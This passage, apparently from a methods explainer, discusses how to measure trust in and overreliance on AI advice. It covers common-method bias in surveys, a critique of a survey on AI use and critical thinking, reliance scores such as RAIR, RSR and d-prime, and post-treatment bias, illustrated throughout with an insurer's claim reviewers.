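If the answering habit affects the commute question as strongly as it affects the other scores, the question will correlate with them at 0.25. The adjustment then reduces the observed 0.36 to 0.15, which is close to the true 0.2, and the remaining difference is noise. But if the question has a method loading of only 0.2, it will correlate with the other scores at 0.10, and the adjusted figure will still be 0.29. A marker is also unlikely to detect habits that concern the survey's topic. A reviewer who believes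 that people who understand AI trust it may answer both sets of questions to match that belief, but it wouldn't affect her answer about her commute.

Some analysts instead add an unmeasured "method" factor to the model and let the software estimate it. In a simulation that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, this approach was right only about 41% of the time about whether method variance was present. They prefer to measure a suspected bias directly, for instance with a scale for the wish to look good, though this controls only for the biases the researcher thought of.

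Changing a survey's design reduces common-method bias more than changing the analysis. Asking about trust in March and reliance in April makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers and match them, and their mood will probably have changed. Podsakoff and colleagues compared 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses. For pairs of favourable qualities, such as job satisfaction and commitment, correlations averaged 1.21 times as large when people gave both answers at the same time. For other kinds of pair, the ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.44. A gap of three weeks to a month can reduce correlations appreciably, but a gap of an hour does not.

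Separating surveys in time does not remove the bias from lasting response habits. Rindfleisch, Malter and colleagues (2008), in *Cross-Sectional Versus Longitudinal Survey Research*, note that the tendencies to agree and to give socially desirable answers persist from one survey to the next. If these tendencies correlate at 0.5 between the two surveys, unrelated traits would still appear to correlate at about 0.13.

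Using a second source usually makes more difference. Correlations between favourable qualities were 1.65 times as large when one person supplied both measures as when they came from different sources, and for other kinds of pair the average ratio reached 2.51. The insurer's usage logs are an obvious second source, since they record how often each reviewer accepts a verdict. A reviewer's habit of ticking high numbers cannot affect the logs, so the method term disappears.

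The logged correlation will tend to be too low. As a reader noted in reply to a blog post by Eckles, method variance that two measures do not share weakens the correlation between them. If the log has a trait loading of 0.75, perhaps because it covers only a few weeks, a true correlation of 0.2 appears as 0.11. The log also does not remove confounding, since reviewers with simple claims would still trust the AI more and accept more of its verdicts.

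In a post discussing work by Hobbs and Ong, Eckles notes that researchers used to large correlations between survey answers come to expect equally large effects when they test an intervention against administrative records. The insurer needs about 58 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36, but about 620 for the 0.11 that its logs would show. A study sized from the questionnaire results would probably find nothing, and the insurer might then dismiss a real link.

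Longitudinal surveys, which question the same people more than once, can also provide evidence about whether trust or reliance changes first. The insurer could measure both in March and again in June, then test whether trust in March predicts a later change in reliance, or whether reliance in March predicts a later change in trust. If changes in reliance consistently come first, the theory that trust drives reliance looks weaker.

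The value of a second survey depends partly on its timing. If trust affects reliance within days, a survey three months later may miss the effect, and if the effect takes a year, three months is too early. Rindfleisch and colleagues add that people often report things on a different date from when they happened. People also drop out between surveys, possibly including those who dislike the system most. If the AI makes a run of bad errors, trust may fall at once and reliance a little later. The fall in trust may then appear to have caused the fall in reliance, even though the errors caused both directly. Rindfleisch and colleagues conclude that cross-sectional data can be about as valid as longitudinal data under some conditions, so a second survey does not guarantee a better causal answer.

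### How serious the bias is

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice. Podsakoff and colleagues consider the problem widespread, citing reviews of almost 13,000 articles in fields from psychology to marketing, in which on average almost 70% of the studies had designs open to the bias. King and colleagues examined 128 survey studies from three leading information-systems journals. Some of these relied on a single respondent when they didn't need to, and more than a third of those did not mention the issue. King and colleagues also report an earlier summary in which one variable explained 35% of the variance in another (a correlation of 0.59) when method variance was present, but 11% (a correlation of 0.33) when researchers controlled for it.

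On the other side, Podsakoff and colleagues name Fuller and colleagues (2016), Bozionelos and Simmering (2022) and Spector (in several papers), who all think the danger is exaggerated. They associate Spector's 2006 paper, among others, with the view that it may be an urban legend. Podsakoff and colleagues mainly reply that Fuller and colleagues and Bozionelos and Simmering relied heavily on studies that had checked for bias with weak methods such as Harman's test. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as reassurance, but it does not show that the bias is large.

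The formula partly supports the sceptics, because noise weakens correlations while shared method usually strengthens them, and the two effects can cancel. With the average variance shares that Podsakoff and colleagues report, a true correlation of about 0.41 would appear unchanged, and stronger correlations would look too weak. The ratios for separate sources are also imperfect evidence of bias, because a colleague who rates someone's attitudes knows less about them, which also lowers the correlation. These ratios vary widely, with the middle 60% running from 0.78 to 2.81 for pairs that combine a favourable predictor with an unfavourable outcome.

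Research on trust in AI is probably among the fields more exposed to common-method bias. Rindfleisch and colleagues cite Crampton and Wagner's suggestion that attitudes and other internal states are the most prone to this bias, and that facts an outsider could verify are the least prone. Trust, self-rated literacy and the intention to rely on AI are all internal states. If those who doubt that the bias is serious are right, the correlations between these states may be roughly the right size, but they would still not show that one causes another.

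### AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed people in the UK about their AI use, critical thinking and cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work such as remembering to a device. The analysis covered 666 responses to a 23-question questionnaire. People who used AI more reported more offloading and scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich hypothesized an association but concluded in the results section that heavy AI use "negatively impacts critical thinking, primarily mediated through cognitive offloading". A survey taken at one time cannot support that causal conclusion.

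The critical-thinking score mixes self-reports with assessed items. Gerlich drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but the full test has 50 items, more than twice as many as the entire survey. Where people rated themselves, their answering habits could have biased the correlation in either direction. A tendency to choose high numbers would raise both reported AI use and reported critical thinking, which would hide part of a negative relationship. People who wanted to look independent-minded would report little AI use and a lot of careful checking, which would exaggerate the negative relationship.

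Gerlich recruited the sample through social media, and 48% of the respondents reported a doctorate. The share among British adults is far lower, so the survey's averages are weak evidence about the public. Gerlich calculated that 384 people would have been enough, but the formula gives the margin of error for a percentage in a random sample and does not correct for an unusual group of volunteers.

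The published numbers also conflict. The paper reports the correlations between its three main variables twice, with different values.

| Pair of variables | Correlation matrix | Summary of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The choice between these columns affects the claim that the effect works "primarily" through offloading. By standard mediation arithmetic, 38% of the link between AI use and critical thinking passes through offloading using the first column, and 57% using the second.

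The same calculation can be run with the variables in reverse order, so that weak critical thinking leads people to offload more and therefore use more AI. Offloading then accounts for 83% of the link by the first column and 53% by the second. Based on the correlation matrix, offloading mediates a larger share of the link in this order than in the paper's. Neither percentage is evidence about the direction of causation, because the calculation assumes the order of the variables.

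Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the scientific conclusions were unaffected. However, the two tables still give identical figures for education, even though they are supposed to describe different outcomes, critical thinking and deep-thinking activities. The replacement table also implies that education accounts for about 86% of the variation in deep-thinking activities, whereas a second test in the paper implies about 2%.

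One regression result also fits poorly with the conclusion. People who relied on AI more for decisions had higher critical-thinking scores after adjustment for overall AI use and other factors. This could have happened because the model included closely related variables, but it is a reason not to treat the coefficients as separate causal effects.

Heavy AI use may still weaken critical thinking, but this survey provides little evidence of how much. The size of its correlations is uncertain even for the people who answered it. To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign people to use AI or do without it for some weeks, then give everyone the same reasoning test.

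### A model of trust and intended reliance

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, combined an experiment with a one-sitting questionnaire. They gave 285 American adults four financial scenarios, such as whether to save a bonus or invest it, each with a piece of advice. Without changing the recommendation, they randomly varied whether the advice read like the work of an AI, a certified planner or an online community, and whether its source was labeled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Participants then rated the advice on ten statements, which produced 1,140 sets of ratings.

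The second-to-last statement, "I would trust this advice if I were in X's situation," measured trust, and the last, "If I were in X's situation, I would feel comfortable following this advice," measured intended reliance. Trust was the strongest predictor of intended reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.594. The full model explained 82.9% of the variance in intended reliance.

Both numbers are less impressive than they look, because participants rated two nearly identical statements seconds apart on the same seven-point scale. Agreeing with one and disagreeing with the other would seem contradictory. Without the other ratings, the model included only the randomly varied features of the advice and the decision, plus how familiar participants said they were with the scenario, and it explained only 14.8% of the variance. Most of the 82.9% therefore shows that people who rate advice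 highly on one question also do so on the next.

To check whether some participants rated everything favourably, Kapadia and colleagues compared each person's ratings of one piece of advice with that person's ratings of the others. The coefficient for trust fell only slightly, to 0.533. This check deals well with stable habits, such as a general tendency to agree, but it cannot remove a reaction to one particular piece of advice. Someone who likes a paragraph may rate it higher on all ten statements.

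The paper's conclusion is mostly worded carefully. It describes a "pathway" from first impressions to quality, trust and reliance, but states that the ratings come from the same task and do not establish a causal or temporal order. The data are also consistent with the reverse order, in which someone first decides that she would follow the advice and then reports that she trusts it.

The experiment does give causal evidence about the features the researchers randomised. Readers rated advice 0.33 standard deviations higher for clarity, reasoning and fit when it was written in the style of a professional planner than when the same advice was written in an AI style. Answering habits cannot explain this difference, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But the recommendations were all meant to be sound, and nobody acted on them. The study can therefore show what makes advice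 appealing, but not whether people would reject bad advice.

### What such surveys are good for

Surveys are good for finding out what people think, know or say they do. The insurer could use one to learn how many reviewers remember seeing the warning, what they believe it means and why they ignore it. A log can show that a reviewer accepts 97% of verdicts, but not whether she agrees with them, has no time to check or fears a complaint from her manager. For figures about the whole workforce, the insurer should survey a random sample and follow up with those who do not reply, because people who volunteer may differ from the rest.

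Survey correlations can also help the insurer decide what to test. If reviewers who say they have no time to open the file also report accepting the most verdicts, shorter queues may be worth a trial alongside the warning. The correlation would justify running the trial but would not reliably predict the size of the effect.

Questionnaires remain useful within the trial. When the warning is assigned at random, answering habits do not differ systematically between the groups beforehand, so they cannot create a spurious effect the way they create a spurious correlation. But the warning may still change how people answer. Reviewers who have just read that they should check every file may report more checking than they do, which the insurer can detect by comparing their answers with the log of files they opened.

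## How overreliance is scored, and against what comparison

Once the insurer has audited its files, it can count how often a reviewer's final decision matched a wrong AI verdict. If 20 verdicts were wrong and she agreed with 13 of them, her overreliance score is 65%. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used an overreliance score. The score measures behaviour, so it avoids the problems of questionnaires, but it counts every match as reliance. A claim that misleads the AI may also mislead the reviewer, who would then have made the same mistake without seeing the verdict.

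### Errors that people make without AI

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, provide a rare measure of how much this matters. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise under each of five displays. One display had no AI output, one had a label from OpenAI's GPT-4, and three added explanations to the label. The AI's label was wrong for four of the 20 tasks under every display. The researchers scored answers the same way throughout, by counting how often participants gave the answer that matched the wrong label, even in the display without AI, where the label was hidden.

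| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong labels, no AI shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Agreed with wrong labels, label shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Difference | +14.4 points | +21.9 points |
| Disagreed with right labels, no AI shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Disagreed with right labels, label shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Difference | −4.5 points | −8.9 points |

People who could not see the AI's labels still gave the same answer as more than half of the wrong ones, which the score would count as overreliance. Showing the labels did mislead participants, but the score without them was already 78% of the tutors' score and 71% of the online participants' score. The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one of these items wrong matched the AI's wrong label. With more options, people working alone would match a wrong label less often.

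The paper calls the display without AI a control group, but every participant used that display at some point, in an order that the researchers varied. A separate group that never saw the AI would give a cleaner comparison, because someone who has just read GPT-4's reasoning on 20 tasks may judge praise differently on the next 20, even without AI output on the screen. Varying the order spreads this carry-over across the displays but doesn't remove it.

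The insurer can measure the warning's effect by comparing warned and unwarned reviewers, without a no-AI arm, because the mistakes both groups would have made alone cancel out in the subtraction. If unwarned reviewers accept 70% of the AI's wrong verdicts and warned reviewers accept 50%, the warning lowers acceptance by 20 points. But the share of the AI's harm that the warning prevents also depends on how often reviewers would get these claims wrong without the AI. If they would get 45% wrong, the AI adds 25 points of error and the warning removes 80% of that. If they would get 20% wrong, the AI adds 50 points and the warning removes 40%.

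The tutoring study's no-AI condition also shows how little people gained from the AI. The AI's labels raised the tutors' overall accuracy only from 69.6% to 70.3%, because the four wrong labels lowered it almost as much as the 16 right ones raised it. Online participants improved from 71.4% to 74.2%. Both groups would have scored 80% by copying every label.

### Scores based on a first answer

Most experiments on appropriate reliance use the two-step design, which records each person's answer before they see the AI's. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) excludes cases where that first answer already matches the AI's, because agreeing with the AI in those cases does not show reliance.

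The simplest score for the remaining cases is the switching rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the "switch fraction":

switching rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

It shows how much influence the AI has, but not whether the influence is good. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures separate the disagreements according to who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite cases:

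RAIR = changes to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 claims alone, then sees the AI's verdicts and decides again. The table gives invented results for her and the names researchers use for each outcome. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of appropriate reliance. In the traditional view, researchers compare only the final decision with the AI's output. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. In the dominance view, researchers judge whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

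| First answer | Verdict | Final decision | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
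| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

She disagreed with the AI on 30 claims and switched on 15, a switching rate of 50%. Her RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her RSR is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Her overreliance is 65% by the traditional score, because her final answer agreed with 13 of the AI's 20 wrong verdicts. But she had already made 10 of those mistakes on her own, and she switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 3 times.

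The labels can mislead anyone who compares papers. In the dominance view, "over-reliance" includes a beneficial kind, here the 12 claims on which the AI corrected her, so a rise in over-reliance could be an improvement.

RAIR and RSR need to be read together. If the reviewer switched without regard to who was right, she would switch equally often in both kinds of disagreement, and the two scores would add up to 100%. Hers add up to 130%, which is evidence that she can to some extent tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If she never changed her mind, her RSR would be 100% and her RAIR would be zero. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) notes that people who strongly resist AI may likewise avoid misleading advice but miss useful corrections. In an experiment with 126 people, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that explanations shown with confidence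 scores raised self-reliance but reduced reliance on correct advice, so reporting only the gain in self-reliance would have made the explanations look successful.

Scores from real datasets suggest that people often switch to the AI's answer too rarely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These scores add up to 114%, only a little above the 100% they would total if people switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Out of every 100 cases, people therefore ended up right on about 17 or 18 of the disagreements, but would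 have been right on 21 if they had always deferred to the AI.

The two-step design may itself make people reluctant to switch. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first guess. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had seen neither the AI's answer nor the first person's, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice the rate at which the first person switched. This suggests that a low RAIR in the laboratory is weak evidence that the insurer's reviewers, who see the verdict from the start, would reject good verdicts as often. The difference is not an exact measure of anchoring, because the first person had already got those cases wrong and the second had not.

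The second person did not always improve the decision, as they rejected wrong advice only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in all ten datasets this procedure beat showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It requires people to be good at the task, but nobody has to judge the AI. The insurer would need a second reviewer for every disputed claim, and disputed cases made up 22% to 49% of these datasets.

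RAIR and RSR also use only some of the decisions in an experiment. A participant who sees 20 claims, four with wrong AI verdicts, may have first answered only two of those four correctly, so her RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the warning appears before the first answer, it can also change which claims the participant and the AI disagree on, which biases a comparison of the groups.

### Rejecting more verdicts or judging them better

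Suppose the insurer's trial finds that the warning cuts acceptance of wrong verdicts from 70% to 50%, and acceptance of right verdicts from 90% to 75%. The traditional score shows a 20-point fall in overreliance, but both changes determine whether reviewers have become better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discrimination from the overall tendency to accept. Imagine that each verdict gives a reviewer some impression of how right it looks, and that she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Right verdicts look better on average, but the impressions overlap. The theory's basic version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated systems, assumes two bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, or d-prime, is the distance between their centres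 in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(acceptance rate for right verdicts) − z(acceptance rate for wrong verdicts)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d-prime of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones. D-prime is about 0.76 (1.28 − 0.52) without the warning and about 0.67 (0.67 − 0) with it. The warning made reviewers demand a stronger impression that a verdict was right before accepting it, but did not make them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

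The small fall in d-prime may be noise. With 200 reviewers in each group, each seeing 16 right verdicts and four wrong ones, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.15 either way, even if every decision were independent. The insurer could not conclude that the warning had made reviewers worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but it would have no evidence that the warning had made them better.

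Whether the warning helps then depends on how often the AI errs. If rejecting a wrong verdict always gives the right answer, as it does when the only choices are to pay or deny, accuracy is:

accuracy = (share of verdicts that are right × acceptance rate for right verdicts) + (share that are wrong × rejection rate for wrong verdicts)

| AI error rate | Accuracy without warning | Accuracy with warning |
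|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 70% |
| 43% | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 62.5% |

The same warning, with the same effect on behaviour, therefore lowers the insurer's accuracy by eight percentage points when the AI is wrong on one claim in five, but raises it by 2.5 points when the AI is wrong on half. The break-even error rate is the fall in acceptance of right verdicts divided by the sum of the falls in acceptance of right and wrong verdicts, or 15 ÷ (15 + 20), which is about 43%.

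Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the insurer may consider some worse than others. When 20% of the AI's verdicts are wrong, the warning makes reviewers reject four more wrong verdicts and 12 more right ones per 100 claims. The warning is worthwhile if catching a wrong verdict matters more than three times as much as avoiding the rejection of a right one. That could be true when the wrong verdict would deny someone cancer treatment, but the insurer has to judge this separately because an overreliance score doesn't measure the stakes.

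Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more recommendations. This is roughly what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, whose participants judged used-car prices. They followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but they overrode wrong advice less often, with the rate falling from 43.8% to 35.4%. These rates imply that d-prime, a measure of how well participants distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, was 0.31 with the plainest display and 0.38 with the richest. At the same rates, the richest display would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been wrong more than about 53% of the time.

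In the tutoring study, too, written reasoning made participants agree more often with both right and wrong labels and had no significant effect on accuracy.

That study also shows a weakness of d-prime when researchers calculate it from simple agreement. Based on the group averages, d-prime was 0.63 for tutors who saw no labels and 0.41 for tutors who saw them. Since the first group had no labels to judge, their score reflects their own knowledge of good praise, which led them to the right answer more often on the items that the AI also got right. Berger and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating d-prime only from disagreements, and their average rates imply a value of about 0.43. The insurer could also compare the d-prime of its warned reviewers with that of a no-AI arm, to see whether a higher value reflects more than reviewers ignoring the AI and using their own judgement.

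### How much better the person could have done

Counting mistakes can point to the wrong remedy. The reviewer who decided 100 claims twice ended with 79 correct, one fewer than if she had accepted every verdict, which suggests she accepted too few. But 13 of her 21 mistakes came from accepting wrong verdicts, which suggests she accepted too many. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to such contradictions because it mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

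One framework treats the decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. It then compares the person's score with the score an ideally rational decision-maker could achieve given the same two answers.

| Quantity | Meaning | Reviewer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | How often she follows the AI when the two recommendations differ | 50% |
| Rational baseline | Score from always following the AI or always following herself, whichever is better | 80 |
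| Rational benchmark | Best expected score from choosing case by case | 90 |
| Best score at her reliance level | Score from following the AI as often as she does, but in the best cases | 85 |
| Actual score | Claims she decided correctly | 79 |

The benchmark is 90 here because she and the AI were both wrong on ten claims, and the example assumes that an ideal decision-maker could settle every disagreement correctly. If she followed the AI 15 times and always chose cases where it was right, she would get 85. The difference between benchmark and baseline, ten claims, is the most that combining human and AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

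reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Her reliance loss is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, and her discrimination loss is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. They total more than 1 because she scored below the baseline. The insurer could recover the first loss by getting her to follow the AI more often in the right cases, and the second by helping her choose better among the cases where she already follows it.

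Measuring how many points someone loses by relying on the AI too much or too little is more useful than measuring how far their reliance is from the ideal level. If the person and the AI were equally uninformed, any reliance level would give the same score, so someone far from the ideal would lose no points.

However, discrimination loss depends on how often people follow the AI as well as on how well they can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Someone who accepts every verdict has no discrimination loss, even if she cannot tell the two apart, because there is only one way to follow the AI every time. All of her loss counts as reliance loss. A fall in discrimination loss is therefore better evidence of improved ability when the reliance level has stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, actions to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

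### What the framework found in three experiments

Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was right about 87% of the time, and people working alone about 51%. Lai and Tan had found that people did better when they received more help from the AI. In the re-analysis, simply following the AI beat the participants' actual performance in almost every comparison, and even an ideal decision-maker with access to the AI's predictions gained little from also having the human answers. The experiment could show whether people followed a more accurate AI, but it was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI together could outperform the AI alone.

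Guo and colleagues also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words with a heatmap, while the reliance loss was similar. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people identify where the AI was better. It is hard to see how, because the figure was the same for every review and so could not show which predictions were wrong.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admission test. Human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve the teams' performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. In the re-analysis, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.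 An intervention that only lowered acceptance would therefore have addressed only a small part of the loss. The teams also achieved only a small part of the improvement over the baseline that was possible in principle.

Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others answered alone first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the overall rate of following the AI closer to the ideal without helping people choose when to follow it. This comparison is less certain than the others because the framework defines reliance relative to a person's own prior recommendation, and people who saw the prediction immediately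 never gave one.

### Whether the benchmark is fair

One objection to the framework is that its ideal decision-maker knows how likely the AI and the human are to be right on each kind of case, which no participant could know. Participants may have seen only a few examples and received no feedback. The ideal decision-maker's advantage is even greater in the main results. Each hotel review or test question is unique, so the data cannot show how often the AI is right on cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues' main method treats the observed data as the whole truth, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers.

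The choice of benchmark can change the diagnosis. Suppose the reviewer's 30 disagreements with the AI consist of 20 claims with complete paperwork, where the AI is right on 17, and ten with missing documents, where it is right on three. Nothing else in the files indicates who is right. The best policy is to follow the AI on the complete files and the reviewer on the others, which gives a total of 84 rather than 90. If the reviewer can follow the AI only 15 times, the best expected score is 80.5.

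| | Benchmark knows every answer | Benchmark knows only the paperwork pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 90 | 84 |
| Best score at her reliance level | 85 | 80.5 |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.6 | 0.38 |

Her behaviour is the same in both columns, but her main problem changes from following the AI in the wrong cases to following it too rarely. The all-knowing benchmark penalises her for not making distinctions that nobody could have made from the file.

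Guo and colleagues reply that the benchmark is an upper limit on attainable performance. It shows how much room there is for improvement and is not a forecast of what an ordinary person should achieve. They also calculated a cautious version, which groups similar cases and checks the resulting rules on held-out data, and they report that it confirmed their conclusions. This is a good answer to the charge that the findings depend on giving away the answers, but it does not make the size of each loss precise. Researchers who use the framework should report both versions.

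The choice of intervention also depends on why the ideal decision-maker does better than participants, which can't be determined from a large discrimination loss alone. If participants could have spotted the AI's errors from the case but did not look carefully, making them slow down might help. If they lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, they would need information about where the AI tends to fail.

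### Why the published results are hard to add up

Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept only experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, so their 22 studies should be among the more careful ones. Even these studies differed in the view they took, with ten taking the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR.

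Thirteen studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance alone. Only about five studies tested whether people's accuracy differed with and without AI advice.

This makes the review's count of positive, negative and neutral results difficult to interpret. The warning in the earlier example would count as positive in a study that scored only overreliance, and as negative in one that scored accuracy with an AI that was usually right. The count also mixes deliberate attempts to change reliance with features of the task and the person. For example, Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty and domain knowledge among the common "interventions" with a negative influence. The mixed results are a good reason to doubt any general claim that interventions make reliance more appropriate, but they do not show that the typical intervention has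 no effect.

Most of these scores also assume that an output is either right or wrong and that the person either accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often has no single correct output. If the insurer's AI wrote a two-page assessment of each claim, a reviewer might keep its summary of the policy, correct a date and reject its conclusion. The insurer would have to decide which of those choices to score before calculating a RAIR or a d-prime.

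## Comparisons made after random assignment, and claims about trust as the cause

Scores such as the switching rate count only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Training may have changed which cases those are, so initial disagreement with the AI is a post-treatment variable, meaning something measured after the intervention that the intervention may have changed. Random assignment makes the trained and untrained groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable once an analyst keeps only the cases or people with a particular value of such a variable.

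### How useful training can produce a worse score

Suppose the insurer randomly assigns some reviewers to a course on reading claim files, then tests everyone in a two-step design on 100 claims that the AI gets wrong. The only options are to pay or deny, so a reviewer who disagrees with the AI has the right answer. Untrained reviewers first disagree with the AI on 60 claims and switch to its answer on 24 of them. Trained reviewers first disagree on 80 claims. These are the same 60, on which they again switch 24 times, plus 20 that the course has led them to answer correctly, though they hold those answers less firmly. They switch on 14 of those 20.

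| Claims | Number | Final errors without training | Final errors with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree with the AI with or without training | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Reviewers disagree only with training | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Reviewers agree with the AI with or without training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All claims | 100 | 64 | 58 |

Trained reviewers make six fewer errors and do no worse on any of the three sets of claims. But the switching rate rises from 40% (24 of 60) to 47.5% (38 of 80), which makes reviewers seem easier to mislead after the course. RSR, the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, falls from 60% to 52.5%. Without training, reviewers got the middle 20 claims wrong from the start, so the switching rate, which covers only right first answers, left out those errors.

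The same arithmetic can make a harmful intervention look beneficial. If a briefing that praised the AI made trained reviewers skim their files and behave like untrained ones, the switching rate would fall from 47.5% to 40%, and errors would rise from 58 to 64.

According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing groups at the same value of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. The effect of the course on switching among the 60 claims in the first row is a legitimate estimand, and here it is zero. But the insurer would see 80 disagreements in the trained group and could not tell which 60 would have occurred without the course. If it assumed that training never removes a disagreement, it could infer only that trained reviewers switched on between 18 and 38 of those 60. The effect of the course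 on their switching rate could therefore be anywhere from a 10-point decrease to a 23-point increase.

Medical trials have the same problem. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives an example in which aggressive treatment prevents some kidney failure but has no effect on anyone's heart-attack risk. Among patients whose kidneys fail, heart-attack rates differ by six percentage points between the two treatment groups because the treatment has changed who is in that subgroup.

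### When a conditional score is safe

A comparison of conditional scores stays randomised if researchers record the first answers before assignment. The insurer could have every reviewer judge all 100 claims alone before drawing lots to decide who sees explanations with the AI's verdicts. The explanations could not affect those first answers, so a comparison of switching rates would stay randomised. The same applies to RSR and to RAIR, the share of wrong first answers that people change when the AI is right.

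Many experiments instead have participants answer one case alone, see the AI's output and explanation, and then move to the next. Only the initial answer to the first case is completely protected from the explanations' influence. By the tenth case, earlier explanations may have changed how people form their own answers. A training course comes before all the initial answers, so it can affect every one of them.

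To evaluate a course, the insurer should count final errors across all 100 claims. The AI gives the same verdicts whether or not a reviewer has taken the course, so both groups have the same denominator. This measure is the traditional overreliance score, and the insurer should also report how often each group rejects correct verdicts.

Researchers sometimes defend a conditional score by showing that the number of disagreements did not differ significantly between groups. A small study could easily miss a difference, and even when the numbers are equal, the cases can differ. For example, training might add 20 disagreements on difficult claims and remove 20 on easy ones.

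### Dropping people after assignment

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviews 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, researchers dropped cases or adjusted their results using a variable the treatment could have affected. Nine of the articles themselves showed that the treatment had affected that variable.

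Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how much such comparisons can distort results. They gave about 1,200 people a short biography of a Colorado judge, and told a randomly chosen group that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her on the Colorado court by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed themselves close to the judge politically, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made her look more conservative, so the subgroup comparison was between conservatives who felt close to her after reading about it and moderates who felt close to her without reading about it.

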